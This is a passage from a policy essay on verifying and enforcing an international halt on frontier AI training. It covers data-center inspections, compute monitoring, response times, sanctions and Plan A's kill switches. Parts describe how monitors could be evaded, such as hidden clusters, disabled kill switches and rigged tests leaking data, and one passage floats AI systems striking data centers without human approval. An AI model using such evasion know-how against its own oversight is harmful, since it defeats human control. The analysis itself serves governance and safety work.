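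Military work makes inspections harder for states to accept. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, four of the five largest owners of AI computing power, have shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion since 2022. MIRI's draft also allows attacks on a violator's facilities as a last resort. A state that admitted inspectors would be showing a rival where its facilities' power supply and cooling were most vulnerable to such an attack.

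The location of a large data center is rarely secret, since Epoch AI maps many of them from public information. The sensitive information is inside, and it differs between countries. A leading state would mainly worry about protecting its models and training methods. A trailing state might want to hide how far behind it was, as Britain did between the wars, or how poorly its own chips worked, or how many chips it had smuggled in.

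The trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets is also harsher for AI than it was for battleships. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive when the banned activity resembles a lawful one, and secret training can look much like running a model for customers. Daley adds that better AI would help inspectors detect violations but also infer more secrets from the same data. Power readings that seem harmless when a government agrees to share them might therefore reveal details of a model's design a few years later.

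One solution is to exempt the most sensitive sites from inspection. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend this omission, arguing that Iran would probably have refused a deal that opened the bases. An AI agreement could similarly exempt military data centers with up to 1,000 H100-equivalents each, and monitors could enforce that limit by tracking chip deliveries. One such site would need eight years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. A country that secretly combined the chips from twenty sites could finish in under five months, so the agreement would also need a national limit on exempt chips.

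### Resumption as payment for access

A halt lets governments offer permission to train in return for inspection access. Daley concludes that under a deal in which both sides keep training, a leader who expects a lasting advantage has no incentive to join the monitoring, while a state that expects to lag may welcome it. During a halt, the leader has more reason to let inspectors in because it cannot extend its advantage until training resumes.

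Whether the offer works depends on what each government expects from resumption. The values below are illustrative, and zero means that the halt continues for everyone:

| Government | Both resume | Cost of admitting inspectors | Both resume, with inspectors | Rival resumes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading, eager to train | +10 | 6 | +4 | −5 |
| Trailing, expects to catch up | +5 | 4 | +1 | −6 |
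| Trailing, expects to fall further behind | −5 | 4 | −9 | −8 |
| Content with the halt, thinks training unsafe | −10 | 4 | −14 | −11 |

If nobody may resume training until every party has admitted inspectors, the two governments that want to train will accept inspections because they gain overall. The other two will refuse, even if inspections place no burden on them, because resumption itself leaves them worse off. A single refusal keeps the halt in force for everyone.

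A government may object to inspections because it fears spying, which is a legitimate concern, or it may cite that fear to prolong the moratorium. The other parties can test its sincerity by answering each objection with a specific remedy, such as inspectors from a neutral country or equipment that the government's own engineers have checked. If it keeps raising new objections and never accepts any version, it is probably stalling.

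Governments could remove the reward for stalling by letting the halt expire on a fixed date unless they renewed it. But a government that wanted to train without limits would then have a reason to keep inspectors out until that date.

The parties could also let each state resume training as soon as it admits inspectors. A trailing state that refused would then fall further behind its rival. In the table it would still refuse, because its payoff is −8 if it refuses and −9 if it accepts, but it would accept if better procedures halved the burden of inspections to 2. The government that thinks training is unsafe would refuse even then. It may be sincere, and the parties should argue with it about safety, because it objects to training rather than to inspections.

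If states can resume training separately as each admits inspectors, the first to do so would train in the open while its rival might be training in secret. This would be safe only if monitors could already account for the rival's chips, which requires access to that state. Governments should therefore make basic access, enough to count chips and guard the large sites, a condition of joining the halt, and offer resumption only in exchange for the more intrusive checks that a higher cap requires. They have the most leverage at the start, when all of them fear an unrestricted race.

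Other incentives could win over a trailing state. Plan A would give middle powers a share of computing power for joining. Washington could offer to ease its chip export controls, and a country that expected to fall behind might then expect to catch up. The chips would also let that country train more if it broke the agreement, so monitors should have access before the chips arrive.

### Making access cheaper

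Managed access lets the host shield secrets unrelated to the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the most developed rules, a host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals. It may also ask inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of visiting all of them. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance by other means.

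Some of the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules would suit data centers. As with logged work, a random sample of 22 racks would have a 90% chance of including at least one from a forbidden run that used 10% of the site's racks. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has about 1,400 racks at 72 chips each, so the host could keep more than 98% of them closed. But an AI agreement could not copy the host's right to log off computers, because inspectors would need to check those computers. The Convention also gives the host up to 108 hours after inspectors enter the country to let them into the site. In that time, the owner of 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP and erase the evidence.

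Inspections that give only a yes-or-no result reveal fewer secrets. In the talks on medium-range missiles, the United States dropped its demand for inspections at any time and place. It proposed instead to monitor a single Soviet missile factory with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, they concluded that their generals were using secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The new inspections would expose far fewer secrets than those in the original American proposal, and both governments now judged the risk acceptable.

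Pass-or-fail tests of logged AI work would leak at most one bit each. Even if a dishonest monitor rigged the results of 1,000 tests a day to leak data, stealing a two-terabyte model would take more than 40 million years. Stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about six hours, however, so the equipment should never have access to the keys. The greater weakness of these tests is that they check only for what negotiators thought of, whereas an inspector walking through a building may notice something nobody expected.

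Reciprocal visits make access fairer but do not reduce what either side reveals. They work best when both sides have secrets of similar value, so a state with the best models would lose more from an equal exchange. Equipment that both sides build together may help more, because the host can check that it collects only the agreed data. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and two years later their governments brought a long-delayed treaty limiting underground tests into force. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) treats this Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent for work on AI, but also warns that such cooperation carries risks.

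Sites in third countries avoid some of the problem by separating training from other work. The parties could require the largest permitted runs to take place in a new data center in a neutral state, with no military work, no customers and inspectors from both sides in the building. A developer would still have to bring its code there, and would need assurance that the host country would not seize the model. Inspectors from neutral countries could also visit domestic sites and report only whether the owner was complying. But both governments would have to trust them to report violations and keep spies off their teams, and the American infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq gives Beijing grounds for doubt.

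### The challenge inspections nobody requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines managed access with a strong right to inspect, including through challenge inspections. The OPCW, which enforces the Convention, reports in *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that no member had requested one since the Convention took effect in 1997. Members instead asked for improvised missions, including in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine and Britain. Even after a gas attack killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called the procedure "uncharted territory".

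As of late November 2026, no request for a challenge inspection in Sudan had been publicly reported. The United States accuses Sudan's army of using chemical weapons in 2024 and imposed further sanctions in July (Flatoff, 2026, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*). The State Department said Sudan's own investigating committee was no substitute for an independent OPCW inspection, while Sudan complained that Washington had ignored its offer to admit American experts (Sudan Tribune, 2026). On November 23, the head of the OPCW said that some members had asked for clarification under Article IX, which also provides for challenge inspections (Sputnik, 2026, *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道*). The OPCW also offered Sudan technical help.

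Governments have good reasons not to request inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and help clear the suspect, and the request might reveal how the accuser got its information. The possibility of an inspection did not deter Syria from violating the Convention, although it might deter other states.

An AI agreement should therefore not rely heavily on challenge inspections to detect violations, and governments need a way to inspect without making an accusation. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's declared bases 18 times a year without giving a reason. An AI agreement could go further and require each party to use its full quota every year, with some visits to undeclared buildings that have large power supplies. Such visits would still depend on the wider relationship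 between the parties. In 2022, Russia refused to let New START inspections resume after a pause for the pandemic.

Many states are behind on even routine paperwork. By May 2025, 51 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 members had not told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter the country, and 49 had not arranged the required two-year visas. The OPCW also loses experienced inspectors because it limits them to seven years of service, although it has begun to rehire some. Naming an airport and issuing visas reveals no secrets, so governments could require both before they raised an AI cap. Failure to do even this would suggest that a state was likely to cooperate poorly with inspectors later.

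### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Neither the American nor the Chinese government announced any plan for foreign inspectors after the summits in September and November. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that Trump wrote on September 14 that the only guardrails America needed were a strong and smart president, and that many in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to protect its lead. A government that believed this would expect to catch up if training continued, so during a halt it could be willing to accept inspections in exchange for a resumption of training.

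Xi has sounded more willing to cooperate on AI issues other than inspections. He told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse, according to the Chinese account in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) considers a sweeping slowdown unlikely but sees an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Such cooperation could give engineers from both countries practice in working together, but it wouldn't settle whether either country would open its data centers to inspectors.

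The American and Chinese governments already monitor parts of their own AI industries. China's mandatory registration and testing of AI models has not dramatically slowed innovation, according to a July study from the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The study suggests that the two countries could discuss such regulation if technical exchanges seemed too risky. In January the Trump administration began requiring checks on buyers of certain AI chips for China, including checks on the buyers' physical security. Companies in both countries are therefore used to some official scrutiny, though a domestic regulator is much less threatening than a foreign one.

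These attitudes may not last. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make adversaries more willing to sign arms agreements. Adversaries that expect deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. If this is right, Trump's and Xi's statements are weak evidence about what their successors would accept.

### The objection that chip controls mean mass surveillance

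Some opponents of inspections also care more about citizens' freedom than about state secrets. Critics of Plan A called its chip controls an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten replies that the controls resemble the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, yet a month's supply costs $14 and most people never notice the rules. Chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and they belong to larger companies.

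The author guesses that the controls would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden. Ordinary phones and laptops would need no license. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on them would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do secretly. Many of the intrusions that critics fear already exist. For example, banks check their customers' payments, and OpenAI's staff have discussed whether to report a user to the police.

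Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that Plan A has drawbacks. The plan would ban training new open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, after 2030, and might tax consumer hardware if production grew enough. It tries to keep AI from becoming concentrated in a few hands by requiring companies to publish their training methods, but a less idealistic government could adopt the ban without that requirement.

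The comparison with medicines is convincing for factories and large data centers, where inspectors would mostly deal with companies, but weaker for other parts of the proposals. Plan A would eventually put software on AI chips that would let either Washington or Beijing stop them at any time, and no drug regulator has anything like it. MIRI's limits on research would require interviews with thousands of scientists, and finding networks of small sites might involve watching internet traffic or registering much smaller clusters. Pressure for such measures would grow every year as algorithms improved, so the objection would become stronger the longer a halt lasted.

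Privacy can also conflict with verification. Plan A would forbid companies from keeping consumers' conversations with AI, but monitors who re-compute random samples need the data center's owner to store the traffic until they have checked it. The owner could keep it sealed inside the data center for a few days and then delete it, but monitors could not recheck old records later with better software.

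## Acting on a violation in time

Finding a forbidden training run in a hidden data center would not stop it, and the host government might have ordered it. The strategist Fred Iklé described this problem in *After Detection—What?* in January 1961, while diplomats were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests. He warned that a government would cheat even if it expected to be caught, as long as it thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction.

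According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, Iklé thought world opinion was a weak response to a violation because memories are short, and he expected economic sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He also saw little deterrence in measures that only restored the military situation that would have existed without a treaty, because a violator would gain if undetected and be no worse off than before if caught. He concluded that governments also had to be willing to punish violators, even if that meant more military spending and a sharper arms race.

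If the other parties to an AI halt reacted to a secret training run in the obvious way, by resuming training themselves, they would only restore the situation before the halt. A violator that had never liked the halt would get the race it wanted, which other parties had joined the halt to avoid.

### The time test

A response comes in time only if

detection delay + time to confirm + time to decide + time to act < completion time

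On 100,000 H100-equivalents, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 29 days. The table applies the test to three kinds of violator, using illustrative guesses in days:

| Step | Company, declared site | Small state, hidden site | United States or China, hidden site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | 2 | 15 | 15 |
| Confirm | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Decide | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| Act | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **6** | **28** | **53** |

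Confirming a violation at a hidden site would take seven days, counting MIRI's five days for answering an inquiry and one for giving access, plus a day for the visit. The company's government could stop the company's training run about a fifth of the way through. The small state's run would be stopped one day before it finished, with 97% of the computing done. At the higher chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume, the small state would finish its run before it could be stopped.

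If the United States or China violated the moratorium, governments would take too long to decide, and better monitoring could not make up for the delay. Even if the alarm came on the first day, the other three steps would take 38 days. If it came on day 15, governments would have to decide in less than six days to act in time.

Thirty days may even be optimistic. In March 2007 Israeli agents obtained photographs from inside a secret nuclear reactor in Syria. Israel did not bomb it until September, although it needed no one's permission and Syria had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. President George W. Bush had declined to attack because American intelligence could not confirm a weapons program. A dispute between the superpowers took longer. American satellites spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983 that broke the treaty on missile defenses, and Moscow admitted the violation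 only in 1989. Neither case had a 29-day deadline, though, and such a deadline might have sped up both.

A violator would also try to prolong every step, mainly by disputing the evidence. Roberts recalls that the Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. He adds that some governments probably find it easier to argue about American evidence than to join in penalties. During each day of argument, the violator could do another 3.5×10^24 FLOP of training, more than it took to train DeepSeek-V3.

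### From a power cut to an attack

Governments could choose among several responses, here in rough order of severity:

| Response | Who can order it | How fast it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut power or internal network links | The host government, or inspectors if the agreement lets them | Minutes to hours | Hidden sites, and hosts that are themselves cheating |
| Stop chip sales and repairs | Governments that control chip supply | Days to order, years to have full effect | Violators that already have enough chips |
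| Fines and prosecution | The host's regulators and courts | A day for an emergency order, months or years for a penalty | Governments, and companies they protect |
| Sanctions | One government, a coalition or the UN Security Council | Days to years to order, months or more to hurt | Large economies and their close allies |
| Sabotage or attack | Any government with the means | Hours for a prepared strike, often years for sabotage | Nuclear powers, and sites nobody has found |

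A power cut is the only one of these options that is fast, cheap and easy to undo. Cutting the site's internet connection would make it harder to send the model elsewhere, but it would not stop training, because the chips exchange results inside the building. Officials would also have to secure the storage drives, since training software regularly saves the unfinished model and the owner could resume training on other chips.

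The same response could reach hidden sites if the chips themselves enforced it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose large clusters that can be shut down remotely or automatically, and chips that work only under a license. They compare this to withholding tax from wages rather than chasing unpaid tax afterwards. If each license lasted a week, a chip without a renewal would stop within seven days, even if nobody knew where it was. Licensing would remove much of the delay from the time test, because a forbidden run would need permission to continue. The chips sold so far have no such lock, however, and a state with years of physical access might break one.

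Governments can start cutting off the supply of chips quickly. In October 2022 the United States restricted American help for advanced Chinese chip factories, and within a week the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. But a cluster that is already running barely needs its suppliers. If chips last five years on average, a site with 100,000 of them would lose about 1,600 during a 29-day run, and the owner could keep that many spares.

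Fines are slow, and current ones are too small to deter a violation. The European Union can fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's 2025 law on frontier AI limits penalties to $1 million per violation. Neither law bans large training runs, but their penalties indicate what legislators have considered severe. Prison sentences for executives might work better, since a company cannot treat them as a business expense. They would also give engineers a reason to refuse an illegal order.

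Sanctions can be fast if governments already agree. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves within days of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but the war continued. Sanctions are therefore nearly useless for stopping a training run in progress, and their value lies in deterring governments from starting one.

An attack can stop a training run if governments know where the run is taking place. Sabotage takes longer to prepare. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, took years of work and broke perhaps 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Similar sabotage of a data center would have to be ready before a violation was detected, and its planners would need to know the site's cooling and control systems. They could prepare for declared sites, but hardly for a building found a week earlier.

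### Companies, small states and great powers

A company is the easiest violator to stop because its own government can send police. But the government may not want to, since a company with the best models may be a national champion or a military supplier. Officials could dismiss a forbidden training run as a misunderstanding until it finished. An agreement could give the government a deadline to shut down the site, say three days after a violation is confirmed. If the government missed it, the other parties would treat the violation as the government's own.

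The United States and China could act together against a small state. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the two to bring in other potential AI developers or suppress their projects, using sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption. The coalition could cut a small state off from new chips and most foreign banking, and it could credibly threaten an attack. This works only while the two powers agree. A small state with a powerful patron could be much safer, especially if the patron secretly hoped to share the model.

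Other governments may not care enough about a violation to help stop it. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's violations of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. An uncontrollable AI would threaten everyone, but a government that did not believe this would have little reason to act against a distant country that broke the moratorium.

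The North Korean case also shows that a quick response to a violation can come too late. According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci said sanctions played an important role in getting North Korea's leaders to make the decisions Washington wanted in the 1990s. The resulting deal collapsed in 2002 and 2003, and North Korea tested its first bomb on October 9, 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions five days later, which would have been fast enough for almost any time test, but North Korea already had the bomb.

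The United States and China are the hardest cases for enforcement, since nobody can send police, an attack could start a nuclear war, and each has a veto in the Security Council. In July 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of testing a missile that the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles banned. A Carnegie Endowment article on the dispute opposed calls to quit that treaty or others in retaliation, and recommended a proportionate response that would deny Russia any benefit. Washington tried for five years to bring Russia back into compliance, failed, and left the treaty in 2019. Waiting did little harm while Russia had few of the banned missiles, but it would not suit a violation that takes only a month.

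Economic pressure between great powers can work faster than that. In October 2025 China announced broad new export controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Three weeks later the two governments agreed to suspend the measures for a year. But both sides could undo a trade restriction without losing face. A government two weeks away from a model it considered decisive would have a strong reason to prolong negotiations until the model was finished.

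*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a 2021 study by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, examines four historical violations, including Krasnoyarsk, Iraq and North Korea. It considers whether the violator and the enforcers differed in their stakes and resolve. For AI, the answer might depend on who was ahead. A trailing power that cheated to avoid permanent defeat would probably care more about finishing than its rival would care about a single breach of the rules.

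### Iran's two clocks

Iran's nuclear program is the best-documented example of slow enforcement. On August 14, 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed undeclared nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The IAEA's director visited Natanz six months later. The agency's board formally found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The council imposed its first sanctions on December 23, 2006, more than four years after the disclosure. In that time, a violator with 100,000 H100-equivalents could have finished about 55 training runs of 10^26 FLOP one after another.

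Some of this delay was deliberate. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating, and Iran suspended enrichment for much of 2003 to 2006. The program was also years away from a bomb, so governments could wait.

In the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, negotiators tried to make the remaining time explicit by using breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the limits. Before the deal, American officials estimated it at two to three months. The deal raised it to about a year by cutting the number of centrifuges and the stock of enriched uranium, which was meant to give other governments time to notice, confer and respond. Breakout time corresponds to the completion time of a training run.

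The deal also limited how long the response could take. Iran could dispute access to a suspicious site for at most 24 days. A complaint about a serious breach could take up to 35 days in the deal's own commission and another 30 in the Security Council. After that, the old UN sanctions would return automatically unless the council voted to keep them suspended, so Russia and China could not protect Iran with a veto. Together, these steps could take up to 89 days, which is well within a year of breakout time but three times as long as the AI run.

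Snapback, the automatic return of sanctions under the Iran nuclear deal, shortened the decision, but a party to the deal still had to trigger it. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback only in August 2025, after six years of political hesitation. The sanctions returned on schedule a month later, but Israel and the United States had already bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June.

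An AI agreement could copy snapback and make it much faster. Once inspectors confirmed an undeclared cluster or a forbidden run, the owner would have to power down the site at once and could restart it only after the governing council voted to allow it, so a deadlock would keep the chips off. Mistakes would be affordable, since a wrongful three-day shutdown of 100,000 chips would cost about $14 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour per H100, and the parties could refund that. A great power could still refuse to obey, but its refusal would settle whether it was cheating, so other governments would not need weeks to argue about it.

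### Plan A's threat to destroy data centers

Plan A proposes a stronger measure for the United States and China, under which each would make its new data centers easy for the other to disable or destroy. American companies would build theirs in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese companies would build theirs in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. Astral Codex Ten adds that cruder kill switches could be used until this technology was ready.

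Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if the deal collapses, the aim is to return to roughly the situation before it, so that nobody can race with the computing power built up in the meantime. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calculates how much faster such a race would be. In the scenario, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

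Those speeds make the time test much harder to pass. Forethought points out that a few days' delay in detection could be too long, because the violator might have finished or copied the model elsewhere before the data centers were out of action. The violator could also have secretly disabled the kill switches and sent troops to defend the sites.

Forethought worries most about whether a wronged government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centers and expect to lose its own in return, or leave both standing and race. The destruction would be enormously expensive and would not put China ahead, because the United States would already have a lead and could have saved its model. Each country would also keep some older chips in storage, in proportion to what it had before the deal, so the ratio of American to Chinese computing power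 would rise from about 2:1 to 10:1. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robot industries, which by then would make up most of the economy. China would do this only if it firmly believed that a fast intelligence explosion would be a catastrophe for everyone.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence supports the objection. Nuclear threats discourage a first strike because the victim would strike back. In Plan A, the punishment for cheating would be a first strike, so fear of retaliation would discourage it too.

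Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers without human approval once they detect a violation. This would remove the decision step but make false alarms far more dangerous. Friedman already warns that vulnerable data centers invite preemptive strikes, seizure, or destruction during a false alarm. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique, notes that radar can show whether somebody has launched a missile, whereas a panel of experts who disagree with each other would have to judge whether a dangerous AI run had begun. It also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. A co-author of Plan A replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the status quo and asked for better ideas.

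Withholding the encrypted messages could be the missing middle step. China could stop sending them to one American data center for a day, then to ten for a week, without destroying anything. A government that hesitated to wreck its rival's economy might be willing to do this, and it could resume the messages if it had made a mistake. Retaliation would still be likely, but it could be just as limited.

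Neither switches nor bombs in Mongolia would stop the illustrative 100,000 missing chips, because those chips are older and nobody knows where they are. Plan A's threat could only punish a hidden run, not stop it. It is also poorly suited to a halt on the growth of computing power, since there would be few new data centers to threaten. Forethought itself leans toward restricting hardware first and letting software advance slowly, partly because this avoids the dangerous build-up.

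### When a threat deters

A government that weighs only expected gains and losses will keep the rules if

chance of a response × cost of the response > gain from cheating

The chance of a response is the chance that monitors catch the violation multiplied by the chance that governments then act. If monitors catch 90% of violations but governments act on only half of those caught, the chance of a response is 45%.

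The penalty needed to deter a violation depends heavily on when governments respond. If the chance of a response is 90% and governments stop the run before it finishes, a penalty of one-ninth of the violator's gain is enough, because the violator also loses the gain. If they respond after the run has finished, the violator keeps its model, and the penalty has to be 1.11 times the gain, ten times as much. If the chance of a response is 45%, the penalty has to be 1.2 times the gain for a response in time and 2.2 times for a late one.

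Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, include false accusations as well. They worked at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and studied inspections of suspicious Soviet sites. On their scale, undetected cheating is worth 1 to the inspected state and a false accusation is worth 0. If accepted compliance is worth W and detected cheating V, the state will comply when

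x × (1 − V) + y × W > 1

Let x be the chance that the inspecting side responds to real cheating, and y the chance that it leaves an honest state alone. Suppose W is 0.6, V is 0.2, x is 90% and y is 95%. Honesty is worth 0.57 to the state and cheating is worth 0.28, so the state complies. Cheating would become the better choice if false alarms led the inspecting side to punish an honest state more than half the time, even if it still responded to 90% of real cheating.

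A decisive lead in AI changes the values. If a secret model was expected to bring lasting dominance, honest compliance might be worth only 0.1 by comparison and detected cheating 0.05. Honesty would then be worth 0.095 and cheating 0.145, so the same monitors would fail to deter cheating. Deterrence would require catching and responding to more than 95% of violations. The model might also help its owner withstand sanctions or an attack, so a late response could do it very little harm. Fear of coming second would give a government another reason to cheat if it suspected its rival of cheating.

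A government's beliefs about AI can reverse this calculation. If it thinks nobody could control such a model, it has little to gain from a secret run and much to fear, so even weak enforcement may be enough to deter it. Convincing evidence of that danger might therefore strengthen a halt more than harsher penalties would.

The other parties could also make cheating less rewarding by preparing to catch up. With a million H100-equivalents at declared sites, and with code and data ready, they could match a secret run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days. They would do this only after a confirmed violation, and the violator's lead would then last days instead of months. Iklé would have called this a restorative measure, which has the usual weakness of leaving the cheat no worse off than without a treaty. Catching up would also double the number of dangerous models, so it suits governments that mainly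 fear a rival's lead better than those that, as MIRI does, mainly fear losing control.

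## Building and testing the system during the halt

Many of the figures in the time test are guesses, such as the 15 days monitors might need to raise an alarm and the 30 days governments might need to decide. A halt would give governments time to replace some of them with measurements. Most of the equipment does not exist yet, and some tasks cannot start until others finish, so the order of work affects how long the halt has to last.

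### A schedule for the halt

This is one possible schedule. The timings are illustrative and assume that nobody did any of the work beforehand.

| Work | What it needs first | Possible before a halt? | Months into the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | Declarations from owners | Partly, from sales records and intelligence | 0–4, or up to 24 for the smallest clusters |
| Guard the large sites | A first list of sites | Where owners volunteer | 0–4 |
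| Train inspectors | Agreed rules on access | Yes | 0–6 |
| Design meters, taps and sealed rooms | A decision on what they must show | Yes | 0–12 |
| Hold trial inspections | Trained inspectors and a first register | Where owners volunteer | 4–12 |
| Rehearse the response | Agreement on who can order a shutdown | On paper | 6–18 |
| Install the equipment | Guarded sites and tested designs | Where owners volunteer | 12–18 |
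| Stage violations | Working equipment at most large sites | Small rehearsals | 18–30 |

The chip count comes first because engineers cannot equip sites that nobody has listed. Scher and colleagues would reduce the number of sites by moving clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents into shared facilities. They would also convert existing data centers above 10,000 H100-equivalents if monitors can secure them. Guards have to arrive before the meters because, as Cankaya notes, somebody has to make sure engineers wire them correctly.

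Engineers also need to know what the tools must prove. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three examples: that a cluster does only inference, that a company is serving a model that has passed agreed tests, and that a training run uses agreed code and data. Some tools can check only one of these claims, so Amodo wants governments and companies to say which matter most. A halt mainly requires the first kind of proof, but a higher cap requires the third. If engineers spent the whole halt on inference checks, governments could enforce the halt but would have no safe way to end it.

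On this schedule the test results would arrive after 30 months, in time to be considered at the review conference that MIRI's draft schedules for three years after the agreement takes effect. If engineers had finished the designs before the halt, they could start installing equipment in month 4, and the results would arrive after 22 months.

### What governments could start now

Scher and Thiergart say the projects that most need an early start include data centers that both sides trust, chips that can only run inference, and better protection against model theft. Governments can do much of this without foreign consent. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States start tracing chips and smuggling routes and pay for trial verification projects that use satellite images. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a dedicated verification project at one of the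 US Department of Energy's national laboratories, with a defense contract for Nvidia to speed up work on the chips.

Requiring monitoring equipment in every new data center might save the most time. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that governments could impose such a rule and that the equipment would become standard after a few years. If computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, data centers that predated the rule would hold only about 15% of the total after two years, leaving engineers far fewer chips to refit. The rule depends on companies building quickly, so it would help much less if governments introduced it during a halt that also slowed chip production.

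In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya doubts that the possibility of verification would by itself persuade governments to slow down. But if leaders came to see AI as an extreme danger and had little time, finished verification research could determine whether a slowdown happens.

Scher and colleagues also describe how governments might reach their agreement in six stages. In the first, the United States and China issue a joint declaration on AI, publish limited data on their chips and start research on verification. In the second, they exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems and give notice of large training runs. In the third, they negotiate the ban and test methods for checking how chips are used. The ban takes effect in the fourth, and the last two are for solving the problems of superintelligence and then building it safely.

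The third stage puts some testing before the halt, while developers are still training frontier models. That would make the tests more realistic but delay the halt. Scher and colleagues call the sequence a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. They give no durations and do not say what test results would be required before the ban could start.

### Time and money

Inspections could begin at once because they need no new technology. Kokotajlo points out that the two governments could send people to every data center to confirm that the chips were cold and switched off. Keeping the chips idle would be the main expense. At an assumed $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, idling the 20 million that existed at the end of 2025 would cost $6.7 billion a week. Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than two weeks of idling.

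Estimates of how long the hardware would take range from six months to five years. Kokotajlo thinks a crash program could have it working in 6 to 18 months. Plan A keeps training going until the mid-2030s, except for a halt of about six months in 2029 for this purpose. During the halt, companies convert existing data centers to inference and build new ones for training. Astral Codex Ten estimates one to two years for the monitoring technology. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could take less than two years to design and test one useful device, a secure processor that sits beside an existing AI chip and can record the contents of the chip's memory. They expect most other methods to need years of research.

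*Verification for International AI Governance* gives the most cautious estimate, rating rules on data center computing as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort. It deliberately assumes the worst, including that developers can train large models across many small sites and that armed forces use AI for secret work. A government planning a halt should lean toward the longer estimates, because a device that works in a demonstration may still fail against a state that wants to defeat it.

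The equipment is cheap compared with the data centers. Kokotajlo estimates that it would cost 0.1–1% as much as each new data center, or $5–50 million for a $5 billion site. Cankaya estimates that the network taps inside a data center would alone cost 0.2–1.5%, or $10–75 million for the same site, so the full set of equipment would probably cost more than Kokotajlo expects. By Cankaya's estimate, fitting taps to data centers worth a trillion dollars would cost $2–15 billion.

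### Breaking the rules on purpose

Companies that build monitoring equipment have every reason to report that it works. Governments can find out by arranging violations without telling the monitors. A staged violation might go like this:

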